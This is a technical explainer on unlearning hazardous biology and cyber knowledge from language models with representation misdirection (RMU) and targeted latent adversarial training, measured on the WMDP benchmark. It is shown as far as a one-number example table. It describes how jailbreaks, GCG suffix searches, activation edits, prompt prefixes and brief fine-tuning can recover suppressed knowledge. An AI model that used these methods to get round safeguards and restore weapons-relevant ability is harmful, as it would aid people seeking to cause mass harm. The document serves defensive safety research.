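# Targeted latent adversarial training combined with representation misdirection for unlearning weapons knowledge

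## What is weapons-knowledge unlearning for, and how is success measured?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained language model while leaving the rest intact. Researchers first worked on it for privacy, to delete particular records without retraining the model from scratch. Some of the work now targets expert knowledge of biology and computer security that could help someone make a bioweapon or attack a power grid. One method for this, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles a model's internal processing of text on those subjects, but some attacks bring the knowledge back. In 2024 researchers therefore added attacks to the training, a technique known as targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), hoping that the knowledge would stay removed under later attacks.

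### Why refusals are not enough

The usual safeguard against misuse is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This leaves the knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the refusal) can still get a full answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the standard test for this kind of unlearning. It argued for removing the knowledge so that a jailbreak could not extract it.

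Li and colleagues were thinking of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's servers. Some providers let customers train a model further on their own data. This can also weaken refusals, but the provider can run unlearning afterwards, just before putting the model into service. Unlearning disadvantages legitimate users, since virologists and network defenders need much of the same knowledge, so they proposed giving the public the unlearned model and vetted users the original. They expected the trade-off to be better in biology, where some knowledge (such as the history of weapons programmes) has little defensive use, than in cybersecurity, where most knowledge is useful for both attack and defence.

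Once a developer publishes a model file, most safeguards other than unlearning are lost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes why. Filters that screen questions and answers run outside the model, so a user can leave them off. Nobody can monitor use centrally or recall a bad release. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but it can't do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Any protection has to be built into the model itself, so unlearning is most needed for open models, where attackers also have the most freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open models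 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge among its priorities for biological and chemical security.

### Tokens, activations and weights

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. An embedding is a vector, so it has a direction and a length, and both matter for the methods discussed later.

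The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction for every token, partly from the tokens before it, and adds it to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. In early layers, a token's vector mostly reflects the token itself, while in later layers it carries more information about what the passage is about. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Zephyr-7B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

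Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a text, and they change with the text. Weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes those activations. Zephyr-7B has about seven billion weights, which stay the same from one text to the next. They are set by training. At each step, a training program runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures the error with a formula called the loss, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes that change. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already been trained, usually with far less data. Both unlearning and the most damaging attack on it are kinds of fine-tuning.

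### What an attacker can reach

An attack's result means little without knowing what access the attack required. Three levels of access are enough here, and each level in the table allows everything the level above it allows.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words given to the model | Input-space attacks, such as jailbreak prompts |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model while it runs, including the token embeddings | Embedding-space attacks and other changes to activations |
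| Weights | The model itself, permanently | Relearning attacks (brief fine-tuning to restore the removed knowledge), pruning, merging with another model |

Everything in the lower two rows counts as a tampering attack. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the older security terms black-box, gray-box and white-box, which depend partly on what the attacker knows about the model. Classifying attackers by what they can alter is more useful for latent adversarial training, because the training simulates an attacker at the middle level, who changes the model's activations but not its weights. Few real attackers are limited in this way, since changing activations normally requires running the model on one's own machine, which also gives access to the weights. The middle level is mainly useful to researchers, as a severe test that takes little compute and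 leaves the model file untouched.

Unlearning has a poor record against fine-tuning. Li and colleagues reported in their first paper that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text brought back what RMU had suppressed, and they did not claim that it protects models whose weights are released. Casper and colleagues found that ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because each step can use many examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800. However, even a few thousand steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

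How much it matters that unlearning can be undone depends on the standard one sets. Shankar and colleagues hold that for hazardous knowledge the minimum worthwhile defence is true forgetting, meaning a model equivalent to one retrained without the dangerous texts, and none of the methods in their survey achieves it. Casper and colleagues set a lower standard. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make the job onerous. By that standard, breakable unlearning could still be worth having if it added a large burden, but at present it does not. Other recent work is also cautious. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, treats unlearning as one of several early-stage approaches. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a new defence but warns practitioners not to treat unlearning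 as a complete guarantee, and recommends using independent audits and access controls alongside it.

### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers need a test of dangerous knowledge to tell whether unlearning has worked, but a public test is itself a hazard. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a compromise. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, comprising 1,273 in biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 in cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber) and 408 in chemistry (WMDP-Chem). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

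The question writers began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how someone might get from an idea to an attack, and asked what that person would need to know at each step. They wrote questions about precursors to hazardous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it. They reasoned that a model lacking this knowledge would probably lack the more dangerous knowledge too. The project dropped anything that experts flagged as sensitive.

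To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, Li and colleagues privately tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. The model's accuracy was close to its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that the proxy holds for more sensitive subject matter, but it comes from one model in one field, and the private questions have the same format as the public ones.

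Unlearning uses two sets of text, neither of which contains the WMDP questions themselves. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains texts on which the model must not change. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from research papers in the PubMed database, including the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical content, and kept those rated 9 or above. They also assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but found that RMU worked better with plain Wikipedia text, because training on a retain set too similar to the forget set reteaches the unwanted knowledge. The test therefore measures whether removal carries over from documents to questions the method never saw. The biology test is slightly easier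 than this suggests, because its questions draw on papers that are also in the forget set.

The WMDP paper did not apply unlearning to chemistry because it was unclear whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Later work therefore reports results on WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber but seldom on WMDP-Chem.

The researcher presents each question with its options and takes as the answer whichever of A, B, C and D the model ranks highest as the next token. Guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points over 1,273 questions, so scores of 24% and 26% are both consistent with guessing. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on WMDP-Bio and 44.0% on WMDP-Cyber. The cyber score starts closer to chance, so unlearning has less to remove. More than 1,200 of the cyber questions concern finding software flaws and turning them into working exploits,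 and many of those require interpreting code or network data, which is as much a skill as a matter of knowing facts.

### Reading a low score

A developer could lower a model's WMDP score to 25%, the level of chance, by ruining the model. Every serious report therefore also includes a test of general ability, most often MMLU, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another unlearning technique, describes as roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. An ideal method would lower the WMDP score to chance without changing the MMLU score.

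Li and colleagues' tests of several older methods on Zephyr-7B show why general ability must also be measured. Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, lowered WMDP-Bio from 63.7% to 50.2%. But it also lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 40.7%, so the model lost more general knowledge than hazardous knowledge. Another method, LLMU, barely changed WMDP-Bio but reduced the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00.

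The MMLU average can also hide damage. Virology and computer security are two of its 57 subjects, so a method could erase a model's knowledge of both with little effect on the average. Li and colleagues report them separately for this reason, along with college biology and college computer science.

Attacks need a measure of their own, since raising accuracy by 20 points means one thing when unlearning had removed 20 and another when it had removed 40. The share of the gap recovered deals with this:

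share of the gap recovered = (accuracy after attack − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

A hypothetical model scores 65% on WMDP-Bio. Unlearning lowers its score to 30%, and an attack raises it to 51%. The attack has recovered 21 of the 35 lost points, or 60%. A recovery of 0% means the attack achieved nothing, and 100% means it completely undid the unlearning. Recovery can exceed 100% if the attack teaches the model something new.

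However, the ratio doesn't show how much the model still knew before the attack. Suppose a weaker method lowers the same model's accuracy only from 65% to 50%, and an attack then raises it to 59%. The attack again recovers 60% of the loss (9 points of 15), but the attacker ends up with a more knowledgeable model than in the previous example, and had a fairly knowledgeable one before the attack. The ratio is also noisy when unlearning lowers accuracy by only a small amount. Zephyr-7B can lose at most 19 points on WMDP-Cyber before it reaches chance, so an error of one point in the score after an attack shifts the ratio by at least five percentage points. The raw accuracies should therefore be reported with the ratio.

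### What a multiple-choice test cannot show

WMDP's four-option questions measure recall and recognition. Carrying out an attack also takes planning, equipment, practical skill and the ability to put many facts together in the right order, which the questions don't test. Li and colleagues therefore infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but not that a high score means a model can use what it knows, since it may still be unable to. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives a similar caution about its WMDP-Chem results, because the test does not show whether a model would give dangerous help in conversation or could apply its knowledge across a task of many steps.

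A low score on a weapons-knowledge benchmark is fair evidence that an unmodified model lacks the knowledge, but it is weaker evidence after unlearning. Training that lowers the score may have removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from expressing it, and the benchmark alone cannot show which.

Some WMDP-Bio questions can be answered from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered text, showed three large models the four options without the question. They scored around 50%, twice the guessing rate. All three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, where three independent random guessers would do so on about 20. The study sets those 405 aside and keeps the other 868 as a harder version, WMDP-Bio Robust. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes spotting the odd option out from inferring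 the question, which can take real knowledge of the subject. Either way, 25% is too low a score to expect from ignorance alone, because a model that knew no dangerous biology but could still compare four options sensibly might score well above it. A model that falls to 25% has probably lost some ability to handle the question as well as the facts. An attack could then raise the score partly by repairing that ability, without restoring any hazardous knowledge.

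WMDP also tests models without reference material, which a user can supply. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively once the researchers gave it a text containing the answer.

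## How does representation misdirection suppress knowledge?

RMU briefly fine-tunes a model with a loss that depends only on activations partway through the model, not on its next-token predictions as in normal language-model training. Training pushes those activations towards one meaningless vector on hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on other text.

### The loss

Training starts with two copies of the model. One is a frozen reference, and training changes only the other. Write h(t) for the activation of token t in the changing copy, at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) for the same token's activation in the frozen copy. The loss is then:

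forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars denote a vector's length, so each term is a squared distance. Before training, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the residual stream and scales the resulting vector, u, to length 1. It keeps u fixed for the entire run. The constant c sets the target vector's length, and α sets the weight given to changes on harmless text. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and alternated between biology and cybersecurity updates.

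The loss uses the activations after layer 7 of Zephyr's 32 layers, and training changes weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7. Within those layers, it changes only the feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs), which process each token separately, and not the attention weights, which carry information between tokens. Other models needed different settings. For Yi-34B, a larger open model, Li and colleagues used the activations from layer 15 and set c to 300 and α to 350.

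The early layers used in RMU were chosen by trial. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found a reason for the choice. With the target length c held at 6.5, RMU worked on Zephyr when it read any of layers 3 to 10 and worked poorly from layer 11 on. Activations grow longer as they pass through the model, so in the later layers they were already longer than 6.5 on forget text, and training failed to reduce the forget loss. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length to a multiple of the original activation's length, which makes unlearning effective at most layers.

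### One training step

Suppose a step uses a sentence from a virology paper in the forget set and a Wikipedia sentence about a cathedral. The changing copy processes the virology sentence as far as layer 7, and the program averages the squared distances from the tokens' vectors to c·u. Both copies then process the cathedral sentence, and the program measures how far apart their vectors are at the same layer. The layers after 7 don't have to run, which saves memory.

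At the first step the two copies are identical, so the retain loss is zero and only the virology sentence affects the update. The update moves the virology vectors towards c·u. It also shifts the cathedral vectors slightly, because both sentences pass through the same weights. From the second step on, the retain loss penalises that shift.

If a virology token's vector has length 2 and lies at right angles to u, its squared distance from the target is 2² + 6.5², or 46.25. A cathedral token that has drifted by only 0.2 adds a larger penalty of 1,200 × 0.2², or 48. Training therefore favours weight changes that move the vectors for forget text a long way and leave those for other text almost where they were.

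The whole run takes little compute. Dang and colleagues used 500 updates with four passages in each. When Li and colleagues trained Yi-34B, the activations on forget text suddenly grew much longer after about 200 updates. Activations on harmless biology and computing texts stayed close to their original length, even though the retain loss never used those texts.

It is less clear how the same weights can treat the two kinds of text so differently. Arditi and Chughtai (2024) offer a hypothesis in an informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. Each neuron in a feed-forward block has input weights, which determine what activates it, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. RMU's code changes only the output weights. Neurons that already responded to hazardous text would still respond to it, but would add the random vector instead of their previous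 output. A preliminary check of this idea was inconclusive. Their measurements do show that, as expected, activations on hazardous prompts abruptly become longer right after layer 7.

### Why later layers cannot use the misdirected activation

The layers after the seventh keep their original weights, but their only input is the residual stream. When they attend to earlier tokens, those tokens' vectors are misdirected too.

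*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits the forget loss into two parts. The first is the squared distance between the average activation and the target c·u, and the second is the spread of the activations around their average. Reducing the loss to zero therefore moves all the activations to c·u, which makes them identical. In the paper's example, a model should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If the activations for both parents reach c·u, the later layers receive the same input for each and have to give the same answer, or none.

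Real models only approach this. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of different tokens within one hazardous question, using the published RMU version of Zephyr. Before the first hazard-linked word, the tokens had distinct activations at layer 7. From that word on, nearly all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one another, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The original model showed no such pattern. Deeper in the RMU model the similarity fell to around 0.3, so later layers transform the activations, but the activations they start from differ little between tokens.

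The length of the target matters as well as the collapse. Li and colleagues' first version, CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's ignorance. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations longer and that the direction was unimportant, so they replaced it with a random one. Length probably matters because each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. If a random vector makes up most of the input, rescaling shrinks everything else. Arditi and Chughtai describe the effect as flooding the residual stream with "junk".

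The RMU model produces mostly gibberish when asked about the suppressed knowledge. Dang and colleagues had it answer 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the score of the top-ranked token at each of the first 30 positions. The scores were generally lower than the original model's, so the RMU model was less confident in its output.

Harmless questions can trigger the same collapse. When Łucki and colleagues asked the model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it gave sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled a word and soon produced nonsense. They suspect a feedback loop, in which a word weakly linked to hazards appears in the answer and disturbs the activations, making further disturbance more likely. The model seems to respond to vocabulary rather than the question's purpose.

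### The original results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models, and the table gives each model's scores before and after. MT-Bench is the conversation test, and the other columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
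| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU removed about five-sixths of Zephyr's margin over guessing on both WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber, and lowered its MMLU score by one point. Its score on WMDP-Chem, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8%, so the model could still handle four-option science questions on a subject that did not trigger the misdirection. When Dang and colleagues repeated the Zephyr run, they got 28.8% on both WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber and 56.8% on MMLU. Adaptive RMU reduced the WMDP scores further, to 23.7% on Bio and 26.5% on Cyber, but lowered MMLU to 55.0%.

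Scores in neighbouring subjects fell far more than the MMLU average suggests. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is no better than guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. College biology fell by only about five points and college computer science by one. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the retain set, because training on Wikipedia text doesn't teach the model where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. The same problem appeared in a separate experiment, where unlearning two of MMLU's law subjects lowered the score on a third, jurisprudence, from 71.3% to 37.0%, even though the model was supposed to retain it.

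Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. For each layer of the RMU model, they trained a probe on half the WMDP questions to pick the right option from that layer's activations, then tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the information.

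The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Łucki and colleagues used a related technique, which treats each layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, and could read correct answers from the original Zephyr only from layer 19 onwards. The model apparently needs the layers in between to work out the answer. If misdirected activations prevent this, a probe will find no answer even if those layers could still produce one from a normal input.

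Li and colleagues' other robustness test used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of tokens to append to a question. The search needs access to the model's weights, though the resulting string is ordinary text. They tested Yi-34B on two questions, one from each subject, using a 20-token string. GCG succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a single data-centre chip. However, two questions are a small sample. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compared eight methods across three model families, and RMU was among those that held up against simple prompt attacks.

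Because RMU changes only three layers, however, Li and colleagues conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They tested this with the fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier, which restored the lost WMDP-Cyber performance. That experiment applied the first release of the method to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr, and the paper did not repeat it with the final version. The fine-tuning also used the same texts that unlearning had targeted, so the model may have either recovered old knowledge or learned it again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* suggests that performance recovers easily because RMU's training signal acts largely along the directions in which activations already vary most, and changes along those directions are easy to reverse.

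### Why gradient-guided prompt search fails

GCG starts with an arbitrary string and a target, usually the opening words of a compliant answer. Its loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce that opening. Trying every token in every position would take far too long, so GCG uses a gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each token were swapped for another. It tests only the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The method is practical only if the gradient's estimates are reasonably accurate.

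Dang and colleagues argue that RMU makes it a poor one. Everything the prompt contributes to the answer has to pass through the activation at layer 7, so the gradient is a product of two factors:

effect of a token on the loss = (effect of the token on the activation) × (effect of the activation on the loss)

If RMU has worked well, every token in a hazardous prompt has the activation c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error. The scale c and direction u are fixed in advance and don't depend on the prompt, so swapping one token for another hardly changes the activation. GCG, which searches for adversarial prompts, chooses swaps using a gradient that is the product of two factors: the token's effect on the activation and the activation's effect on the loss. The first factor is close to zero for every token GCG might try, so the product is too, and the search gets almost no information about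 which swap to make.

The argument is plausible but theoretical, because Dang and colleagues ran no new attacks and did not measure the gradients. They took Li and colleagues' two failed searches as implicit confirmation. The assumption is also an idealisation, since in Łucki and colleagues' example the tokens before the first hazard-linked word kept distinct activations. A small error also does not guarantee a small gradient, because a nearly flat surface can still have steep ripples, though these would mislead the search. The account should fit best when c is large, because Dang and colleagues found that activations on forget text align more closely with u as c increases.

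Łucki and colleagues' experiments suggest another reason GCG failed. GCG assumes that a model that has begun a compliant answer will continue it. When they gave the RMU model the beginning of a correct answer, at various lengths, it still produced gibberish, so GCG would have gained little even if it had found a prompt that elicited its target opening.

The string's position also matters, because a token's activation depends on the tokens before it but not on those after it. Only text placed before a question can therefore keep the question's words from triggering the misdirection. A modified search that Łucki and colleagues designed to find such text later recovered much of the lost accuracy.

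### Hidden from a search, or removed?

A flat gradient shows that one way of recovering the knowledge is blocked, but it is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. Researchers who study attacks on neural networks call this gradient masking, where a defence defeats gradient-based attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

The two-factor product shows how that could happen here. RMU shrinks the first factor, the effect of a token on the activation, but not the second, because the later layers still respond to changes in the activation they receive. An attacker who can edit activations after layer 7 doesn't need the first factor. Fine-tuning can restore the first factor by changing the weights that map hazardous text to c·u. RMU also leaves 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers unchanged, so any hazardous knowledge stored in them is still there.

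*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) argues that RMU and several other methods "hide rather than erase" knowledge. It compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Words from the forget set are the trigger, and the random vector is the response. On this account, a model can fail on a harmless question because it contains a single word from the forget set.

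RMU may do more than hide knowledge. If Arditi and Chughtai are right about the neurons, it also destroys whatever those neurons used to contribute. When they removed the random component from the activations, they recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it.

RMU's forget loss trains the weights to send activations to c·u, but it uses only the activations that unaltered forget text produces. Training therefore does not prepare the model for an attacker who shifts those activations on the way. A small shift might be enough to avoid the misdirection and let the later layers work normally. Targeted LAT was meant to address this weakness by adding an attacker that makes such shifts during training.

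## How is the latent attacker added to representation misdirection?

RMU-LAT keeps both terms of the RMU loss. Before computing the forget term, the training program searches for a small change to the activations that would make the hazardous text easier for the model to predict, then trains the model with that change in place. The technique comes from a method for making image classifiers harder to fool.

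### Ordinary adversarial training

A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to see can make an image classifier name the wrong object. Adversarial training makes such changes to the training pictures and trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one problem nested inside another:

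minimise over the weights: average over examples of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is the change to the picture. The attacker and defender are routines in the same training program. The attacker handles the inner problem by finding the δ that raises the loss most, and the defender handles the outer one by changing the weights to bring the loss back down.

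A δ is normally allowed if its size is at most ε, the perturbation bound. (This ε is unrelated to the small random error in the argument about GCG.) Without a bound, the attacker could swap in a picture of something else, and the label would no longer be correct. The bound also makes the goal exact, because if the loss is small for every allowed δ, no allowed attack can succeed. This guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or other kinds of attack, such as fine-tuning.

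Nobody can try every allowed δ, so the attacker uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from some small δ and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It takes a short step in that direction, and if the step has made δ too long, it moves δ back to the nearest allowed point. Then it repeats. When ε limits the vector's length, one round is:

δ ← δ + η × gradient

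if ‖δ‖ > ε, then δ ← ε × δ / ‖δ‖

The number η sets the step size. Suppose ε is 2 and a step leaves δ at (3, 4), which has length 5. The second line multiplies δ by 2/5, giving (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and the same direction. Mądry and colleagues capped the change in each pixel separately, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

PGD can get stuck at a δ that is only locally optimal. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand other gradient-based attacks. Under the strongest attack they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, and their best for small colour photographs kept 46%. Language models are much larger and do a different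 task, so the clustering may not carry over to them.

### Moving the attack inside the model

Text doesn't suit this method well, because a token can't change by a small amount. Activations can. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, therefore applied the change partway through the model. Write f for the layers before that point and g for the layers after it, so that the model's normal output is g(f(x)). Ordinary adversarial training uses g(f(x + δ)), and latent adversarial training uses g(f(x) + δ). In the untargeted form, the attacker's objective is:

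maximise over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The desired output is y, and any departure from it counts as success for the attacker.

The researchers wanted to protect models against failures that developers had not found, such as new jailbreaks and trojans (backdoors planted through the training data), rather than against someone editing activations. They reasoned that a model's activations represent concepts more compactly than its inputs do, so a small shift in the activations might trigger a failure even if nobody knew a prompt that would. Some shifted activations correspond to no possible input, which lets the training cover more failures but can also mean training on states the model would never reach. To limit that, they clipped the shifted activations to the range of values in the current batch.

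Latent attacks had mixed results in tests on models with planted trojans. Researchers fine-tuned the models on clean data using latent attacks, input attacks or random shifts of the same size as the latent attacks. For an image classifier, latent attacks gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. For a text classifier, their overall advantage over attacks on the token embeddings was only about 1%. In some configurations, training with either latent or input attacks made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

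Choosing ε is also less straightforward for a model's activations than for an image. Pixels all have a similar range, but activations vary far more along some directions in the residual stream than others, so shifts of equal length may differ greatly in effect. Casper and colleagues tried a distance measure that corrected for this and found that it made no clear difference.

### Giving the attacker a target

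An untargeted attacker can succeed without producing anything dangerous. If the desired output is a refusal, gibberish counts as a success, although no real attacker would have a use for it. Casper and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work, and later in 2024 a larger team that included Casper took them up. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed the attacker's objective to:

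minimise over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

Here ỹ is a specific unwanted output. PGD works as before, except that each step subtracts the gradient because the attacker now minimizes a loss.

For jailbreaks, ỹ is a harmful answer and y is a refusal. For unlearning, no question and answer are needed, because the forget text itself serves as ỹ. The attacker tries to make the model good at predicting a virology paper again, one token at a time:

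attacker's loss = −sum over forget-set tokens of log P(next token), computed with δ in place

An untargeted attacker against RMU would instead push the layer 7 activation as far from c·u as possible. Both attackers disrupt the misdirection, but only the targeted one searches for perturbations that make the model produce the hazardous text again.

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped the training would do more than make the model resist this one attack. Fine-tuning often suppresses an ability but leaves the mechanisms behind it intact. They hypothesised that training against an attacker that keeps reactivating those mechanisms would do more to remove them. They say their results support this hypothesis but don't confirm it.

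### The training loop

Sheshadri and colleagues applied RMU-LAT to Zephyr-7B, using Li and colleagues' forget sets for biology and cybersecurity, and WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles) as the retain set. They kept the original c and α and trained the same weights. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text.
2. Run the forget text through layer 6 and add a vector δ to each token's activation. Run the remaining layers and compute the next-token loss. Use PGD to adjust δ so that this loss falls, keeping δ within the bound ε. The weights don't change during this search.
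3. Hold δ fixed. Run layer 7 on the shifted activations and compute the RMU forget loss from its output.
4. Run the retain text through the changing copy and the frozen copy without any δ, and compute the RMU retain loss.
5. Add the forget loss to α times the retain loss and update the weights to reduce the total. Then start again with new text and a new δ.

If F stands for layer 7 and h₆(t) for the activation that token t brings to it, the forget loss in step 3 is:

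forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖F(h₆(t) + δ(t)) − c·u‖²

Step 2 accounts for most of the extra computation. RMU on its own can stop after layer 7, but the attack requires a next-token prediction, so every PGD step also uses the remaining layers. The combined method still takes little compute by the standards of language-model training, and each run took less than 12 hours on a single data-centre chip.

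The training can also use a modest amount of text. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) built their own version for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a slightly larger open model, and unlearned only biology. They used 1,600 forget passages of up to 512 tokens each, at most about 820,000 tokens in total, and no more than 1,600 passages of WikiText.

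The attack applies only to forget text, so training does not teach the model to behave normally when its activations on harmless text are disturbed. This could matter because some harmless questions already trigger the misdirection in plain RMU models.

### Where the perturbation enters

The method requires choosing at which layer to add δ, which layers to train, and at which layer to measure the distance to c·u. To keep the search manageable, Sheshadri and colleagues kept Li and colleagues' settings for the last two and varied the first. They got their best results by adding δ to the activations just before the RMU layer, which for Zephyr means between layers 6 and 7.

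In most of their other experiments, they attacked several layers at once. Against jailbreaks, for example, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Attacking those layers would be useless here because the forget loss depends on the activation at layer 7, which later layers cannot alter. RMU-LAT therefore never trains the model against an attacker who edits activations after layer 7.

When Sheshadri and colleagues attacked two layers before the RMU layer, they had to use a smaller perturbation size ε, because the attacker otherwise kept the model from unlearning at all. One likely reason is that activation vectors are shorter in earlier layers, so a shift of the same length is proportionally larger. They chose ε by trying a range of values, and they report that layer, perturbation size and dataset all strongly affected how well latent adversarial training worked.

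Their appendix contains a formula that doesn't quite match this description. Equation 15 gives the forget loss as:

average over forget-set tokens of ‖M(t) + δ − c·u‖²

where M(t) is the updated model's activation. Taken literally, this adds δ to the output of layer 7, after all the trained weights have done their work. The expression is the same as ‖M(t) − (c·u − δ)‖², so a constant δ would only move the target from c·u to c·u − δ. The model would be doing ordinary RMU with a slightly different random vector. In practice δ varies with the text, so the target would move around within a distance ε of c·u. Even so, the trained weights would never process a shifted activation and could not learn to correct one. Wherever they put layer 7's output, the attacker could still move it by up to ε in any direction.

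The main text and the appendix on training details both put the attack before the RMU layer, and the algorithm above follows them. Equation 15 is probably shorthand. It also has some justification, because a layer's output is its input plus a correction. If δ enters before layer 7, the output is:

F(h₆ + δ) = h₆ + δ + correction(h₆ + δ)

The δ appears as an added term, as in Equation 15, but it also appears inside the correction. The trained weights can therefore respond to δ, and their correction has to cancel it to reach c·u. Sheshadri and colleagues released their code, including a notebook for WMDP unlearning. The repository's README describes shifting the residual stream and training under the shift, but it doesn't specify the layer for RMU. Anyone reproducing the method should check the notebook, because the two versions train different things.

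### A one-number example

The difference between them is easier to see if each activation is a single number. Let layer 7 turn its input a into w·a + b, where w and b are its weights. For forget text, the input is 1 and the target output is 6.5. For retain text, the input and target output are both 0. The attacker can change the forget input by up to 0.5 in either direction.

| Layer | Forget text, no attack (a = 1) | Forget text, attacked (a = 0.5) | Retain text (a = 0) |
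|---|---|---|---|
| w = 6.5, b = 0 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |
| w = 0, b = 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Bent line (below) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

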